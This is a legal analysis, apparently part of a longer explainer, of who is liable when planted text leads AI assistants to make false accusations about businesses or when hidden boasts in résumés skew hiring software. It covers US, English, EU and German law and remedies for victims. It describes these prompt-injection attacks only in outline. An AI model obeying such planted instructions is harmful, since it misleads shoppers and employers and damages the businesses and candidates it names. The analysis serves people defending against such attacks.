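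The Lanham Act, the main US law on false advertising, lets a business sue a competitor that misrepresents its goods or services in advertising. A federal judge in Illinois recently applied it to text aimed largely at an algorithm. Montway and SGT, which arrange car transport, accuse their competitor Nexus of placing links to their websites on untrustworthy sites to damage their ranking in Google's results. Some of the links included wording such as "online casino" or "hiding illegal funds".

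In June 2026 the judge let the claims for false advertising and trademark infringement go ahead (Tushnet, *court allows TM and false advertising claims*, 2026). The judge, who compared the campaign to negative advertising, accepted that the wording could be literally false because the links led to car transport companies. The judge dismissed a claim under California's unfair competition law because the companies had not identified any California customer whom the links affected.

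Tushnet criticises the ruling because the alleged harm is "purely algorithmic" and would be the same if no customer ever looked at the links. The objection is weaker if planted text leads an assistant to make an accusation that shoppers read in its answer. Montway and SGT still have to prove that they lost customers because of the links, which may be difficult if Google ignores most spam links, as it says it does.

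A claim for interference with business would probably add little. WickFire lost its award against TriMax because it could not show a broken contract, and shoppers who decide not to buy a Birch have no contract to break. Many US states also allow claims for interference with likely future customers, but they usually require conduct that is wrongful in its own right, such as defamation.

### Computer-misuse laws

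The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who access a computer without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence plate database had not broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his reason for using it was improper. The same reasoning would help a reviewer who plants a prompt injection through a public form, since the reviewer has permission to use the form.

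Another part of the Act covers sending information or a command that intentionally damages a computer, and the Act defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a system. A prosecutor could argue that planted text does this by corrupting a summary. The Birch's maker would have a harder time with a civil claim because its loss would be in sales, and the justices in *Van Buren* described the losses the Act covers as technological harms, such as corrupted files.

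English law may fit better. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts meant to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data. In 2006 the High Court considered the case of a teenager who had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The judges held that the owner of an email system consents to ordinary messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, the owner of a shopping site who invites reviews doesn't consent to commands aimed at the site's software. The Act is a criminal law, though, so the Birch's maker could not use it to sue.

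### Rules on fake reviews

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, in force since October 2024, forbids businesses from writing reviews that claim to be by customers who don't exist or never used the product. It also forbids paying for reviews on condition that they are negative, so it can cover attacks on competitors as well as self-promotion. The Alder's maker would break the rule by posing as an unhappy Birch customer on the review site, even if it expected only AI systems to read the review. The rule would probably not cover a false claim on an ordinary web page, or an instruction on the Alder's own product page, because neither is a customer review.

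The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes and against false or misleading information derived from reviews. An AI-written summary appears to count as information derived from reviews. If so, a British shopping site must take reasonable steps to keep planted claims out of its summaries, although the Act doesn't mention planted text.

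The FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a business up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But neither set of rules lets the Birch's maker sue for its lost sales, so it would have to persuade a regulator to act.

### Proving who wrote the text

The Birch's maker would have a good case against a rival who admitted writing the accusation. Without an admission, the maker would have to show that the rival wrote it and that it influenced the assistant's answer.

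The review site will have some record of the account. In the US, a claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the site to reveal the account's details. Courts usually require some evidence first, to protect honest critics who want to stay anonymous. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Doe v. Cahill*, the claimant must have enough evidence of defamation to survive an attempt to end the case before trial. English courts can also order a site to identify a wrongdoer if the site became involved in the wrongdoing.

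The account may lead only to a false name or a marketing contractor who won't identify the client. Even a court order to inspect a competitor's devices may not be enough, as the satellite phone seller Satmodo found in its click-fraud case.

The claimant must also show that the model didn't invent the accusation or take it from another page. The Birch's maker may therefore need the operator's logs even if it wants to sue only the rival. The operator is also much easier to find than an anonymous reviewer, which helps explain why the best-known suits over AI statements are against AI companies.

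### Lawsuits over statements by AI systems

In each of the four best-known US suits, the claimant blames the AI company for the false statement and does not allege that anybody planted text.

Only one of these cases has reached a judgment on whether the company is liable. A journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent reasons the Georgia court gave: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any damage that the law would compensate.

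The first reason depended heavily on the reader. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, and had seen repeated warnings about mistakes. He found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. A shopper comparing kettles is less likely to check an accusation against one brand, and might buy another without learning that the accusation was false.

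Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has better evidence of damage. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government body had ever sued it. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claims were false.

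Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls Wolf River's case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the company can point to lost business and does not appear to be a public figure. In January 2026, ten months after Wolf River sued, a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling did not address whether Google had defamed the company.

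Public figures suing for defamation have to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Most states require a private claimant to prove only negligence. A little-known kettle maker would probably count as private. The activist Robby Starbuck, who is suing over 22 statements by Google's AI systems, including false accusations of sexual assault, is a public figure.

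In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck says he complained in 2023 about earlier falsehoods, then wrote twice to Google's legal department in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements. Adams held that these warnings might help prove actual malice. Google relied on the Walters case, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence about the warnings that ChatGPT gave its users.

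Starbuck may still lose, because at this stage Delaware courts accept the claimant's allegations as true and ask only whether a claim could possibly succeed. One of his allegations is that Google's AI generated an admission that it had told 2,843,917 people falsehoods about him. This is weak evidence because he accuses the same system of making things up.

James Keene also relies on his complaints to Google. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene says the company apologised privately and called the statements an unknown error by its AI. Google argued that its AI Overviews carry a warning about mistakes, but the judge found that the two sides still disputed whether a warning had appeared.

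Planted text would matter most to the question of fault in these cases. An operator could argue that it relied on a source and was itself deceived, as a newspaper might when somebody forges a document. That defence would be fairly good for the first false answer, but much weaker if the assistant kept repeating the planted text after the victim had identified it.

Starbuck says Google's AI admitted to a deliberate bias against him. Google asked the judge, Adams, to infer that manipulative prompts had produced this admission, but Adams would not assume that without evidence. An operator that blamed planted text would likewise have to prove it, probably from its own logs. The victim could then use that evidence to look for the attacker.

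### Whether Section 230 covers AI answers

Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The review site is therefore safe from a defamation claim over the Alder's review, even if it leaves the review up after a complaint. But a company that helps create the information loses this protection. If a shopping site publishes both the reviews and an AI summary of them, it might be immune from a claim over a false review but liable for a summary that repeats the accusation.

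Many lawyers think that Section 230 doesn't cover AI answers. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't protect AI-generated content. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* says more cautiously that Section 230 might not apply if a court considers the AI to be the company's own product. The early cases have done little to settle the matter. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many disputes over conversational AI are proceeding on theories that don't depend on Section 230. Google's three arguments for dismissing the Starbuck case didn't include Section 230.

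Operators have a better argument when an accusation actually came from someone else. In 2016 a federal appeals court considered a Google search result that ran together two entries from a list of Texas court cases. One was a case brought by Colin O'Kroley and the other concerned indecency with a child, so the result seemed to connect O'Kroley with the offence. The court held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from another website and Google had only shortened them automatically.

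How much an operator can rely on that decision would depend on the assistant's wording. A sentence reporting that one reviewer accuses the Birch's maker of fraud is much like a search result. A sentence that calls the company a fraud in the assistant's own words is less like one, and a sentence that adds invented details is even less so. Planted text might therefore give an operator a defence that it would not have if its model had made up the whole accusation.

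Websites have less legal protection in Europe than in the US. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that hosts reviews can lose its immunity if it learns that a review is illegal and does not act quickly. In England, a website operator can lose one of its main defences if the victim can't identify the author and the operator ignores a proper complaint. So the Birch's maker would have more reason to complain to the review site in Europe.

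### German rulings on AI answers

German courts have gone further than American ones in holding operators responsible. In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that confirmed the suspicion, described subscription traps, and connected the publisher with other, apparently disreputable companies. On 28 May, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making or spreading most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

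Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. The judges disagreed because the overview answered the question in its own words, organised the material under its own headings and gave the reader advice. They also rejected the argument that readers could check the links. A newspaper is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if a careful reader could find the truth inside.

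LG München I's most important reason was that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies. The court reasoned that if Google were not responsible for the claim of a connection, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because no other website had made it.

Planted text would remove that reason, since another website would have made the accusation. The judges also expected Google to check an overview against its sources. That check would reveal an invented claim but not a planted one, because the accusation against the Birch's maker would be in the review.

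Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case where the AI text stayed closer to its sources. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews mentioned its brands while directing users to cheaper imitations. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the judges noted that the text reflected the search results and linked each statement to one of them. They found that Google had not used the trademarks as its own. The ruling is only a rough guide to cases about false accusations, because trademark law applies a different test. But it suggests that a German operator is legally safer if it repeats a planted claim briefly, with a link, than if it uses the claim to write a warning to shoppers.

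An operator that was tricked could still face an injunction in Germany. The Munich judges applied a rule that anyone who infringes another's rights must stop, even if they were not at fault. Fault matters if the victim seeks compensation, which the publisher had not done.

Other German courts, in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, have accepted that a company can be held legally responsible for what its AI system tells people, though their rulings rest on different laws (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The Frankfurt court still rejected the claim because it found that the AI overview was not false when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*.

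The Hamm case concerned a medical practice whose chatbot misdescribed its doctors' qualifications. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares it to a 2024 Canadian decision, because in both cases the company was responsible for its own chatbot's statements. That is easier to justify than holding an operator responsible for a lie that an attacker injected.

Neither ruling is settled yet. Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling, according to Security Management. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the Hamm ruling as not final in June.

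### Whether the attack excuses the operator

An operator sued for defamation will rarely succeed by arguing that the attacker caused the harm and that the operator was only another victim, because a publisher that repeats someone else's lie is responsible for its own publication. The attacker's deception matters only to whether the publisher was at fault.

The argument has more force in a negligence claim, where the Birch's maker would say the operator should have protected its system better. A later crime by someone else can break the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm. But US courts generally don't accept this defense when the crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a shared hallway. The landlord knew of earlier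 crimes in the building and had let its security decline.

An operator in 2026 could hardly claim that planted text was unforeseeable. Greshake and colleagues published demonstrations of the attack in February 2023, and the largest AI developers have since written about it at length. The attack alone is therefore unlikely to break the chain of causation between the operator's conduct and the third party's harm.

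The Birch's maker would still have to show that the operator was negligent. Some US judges ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the earlier example, the defence would have saved the kettle makers far more than it cost the shopping site, so a site that didn't use it would fail this test. But a site that used good defences and still let through an unusual attack might not be negligent, since nobody knows how to prevent every attack.

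The bigger obstacle is that a court considers carelessness only if the operator owed the claimant a duty of care. The landlord in the Kline case had a contract with the tenant, who was physically injured, whereas the maker of the Birch has no contract with the assistant's operator and has lost only money. US and English courts seldom let one business sue another for negligence in those circumstances, partly because one mistake could then lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of strangers. A defamation claim avoids this problem because defamation law protects reputation directly, but it can't help a seller whom the assistant merely left out.

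### The model's developer

The company that operates ChatGPT also developed its model. But if a shopping site builds an assistant on another company's model, a claim against the model's developer is less likely to succeed, because the developer didn't choose the sources, write the site's instructions or decide to show the answer to shoppers.

The Birch's maker could argue that the model was a defective product because it followed a stranger's instructions. US product liability law mainly covers injuries and property damage, and most states exclude purely financial losses.

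The EU's new Product Liability Directive looks more promising at first. It covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It also deals directly with the causation argument, because a manufacturer can't reduce its liability by arguing that a third party's act contributed to the harm. The directive's introduction gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness in the product.

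But the directive doesn't cover the losses that planted text usually causes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or lost data. A person can recover lost income that results from such an injury, but not income lost because an AI system damaged their reputation or ranked them too low. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue for other kinds of harm from AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

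### Rejected job candidates

The main US lawsuit over AI in hiring concerns discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and received only rejections. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023.

Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed part of the decision to its software. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

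Mobley doesn't allege that anyone planted text, and discrimination law would be little use to a candidate who lost a place to a rival's hidden boast, because the loss wasn't due to age, race or disability. The case is useful here for the idea that candidates can sue the company that supplies the software, even though they have no contract with it.

Credit-reporting law might help more. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that compile reports on people for employers as well as lenders. It requires them to show people their files, investigate disputes and follow reasonable procedures to make the reports as accurate as possible. In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold, which makes software for assessing applicants, claiming that its scores are reports of this kind. If the courts agree, candidates could see what the software recorded about them and challenge mistakes.

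That suit doesn't involve planted text either. The right to dispute a report would help most if somebody had planted a false claim about the candidate, such as an invented criminal record. It would help less if a rival had used hidden text to raise their own score, because the candidate's report could be entirely accurate and the error would be in the rival's file, which the candidate has no right to see.

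The EU's AI Act deals more directly with planted text. It classes most software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk, and requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. This duty seems to cover hidden instructions in a résumé. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2027 for hiring software and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. A shopping assistant isn't normally high-risk, so the duty would not protect the maker of the Birch.

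A company that breaks the duty can be fined, but the AI Act doesn't entitle the rejected candidate to compensation. In the Munich case, LG München I noted that the Act only lets victims complain to a regulator, though they keep any rights they have under other laws.

One of those other laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and usually gives them the right to have a human reconsider. An employer can't necessarily avoid these rules by having a manager approve the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, and the same reasoning could apply to a job candidate's score.

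The GDPR also lets people request a copy of the data a company holds about them and any available information about where it came from. If planted text names a candidate, a request could reveal both the text and its source, though the company can withhold details to protect other people's rights. If another applicant hides a boast in their own résumé, a request would probably not uncover it because the boast doesn't mention the victim. Companies can't use these rights, as the Munich publisher found, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

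### What a victim can do now

A business that finds a false AI answer about itself should save the answer, the question, the date and any links, then repeat the question several times. The answer may change by the next day, and a court may want proof that other people could have seen it. In the Munich case, Google would not admit that the overviews had appeared, and the judges relied partly on copies emailed at the time.

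The next step is to notify the operator. The notice should identify each false statement, explain why it is false, and name any page the victim suspects. An operator that only compares the answer with its sources won't otherwise discover that a source is false. Notice also strengthens a later lawsuit, because the operator can no longer claim that it didn't know. Some US states limit damages for people who sue without first asking for a correction, and Walters could not seek punitive damages in Georgia partly for that reason.

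Operators don't always make it easy to complain. The Munich publisher's lawyers sent Google a letter and an email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February. It is therefore safer to use the operator's form as well as writing to its lawyers.

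The victim can also ask the website hosting the planted text to remove it. The victim should save a copy first and ask both the website and the operator to preserve their records, because deleting the text may remove evidence of who wrote it. A correction can stop future harm, but it doesn't reach shoppers who have already bought something else.

Individuals in the EU can use the GDPR to ask for records without going to court. Companies usually need a court order or a lawsuit, and so does almost anyone in the US who isn't covered by credit-reporting law. In England, California and New York, a person normally has one year to sue for defamation, and a victim could spend much of that year trying to find out who planted the text.

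A German injunction is probably the quickest remedy for a business that mainly wants the statements to stop. The Munich publisher obtained one 128 days after it first recorded the overview, while Wolf River still had no decision on whether Google was liable after its first ten months in court. Munich judges usually expect a claimant to apply within about a month of discovering the problem. The injunction does not compensate the business for sales already lost.

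In the US, a lawsuit makes most sense for a business that can name customers who left because of a false statement. Suing is also risky, because many states let a defendant recover legal fees if a court dismisses a weak defamation claim early. For a seller left out of an assistant's results without notice, or a candidate who lost an interview to a rival who hid a boast in an application, the best option at present is to ask the operator to check the result, though the operator may have no legal duty to do so.
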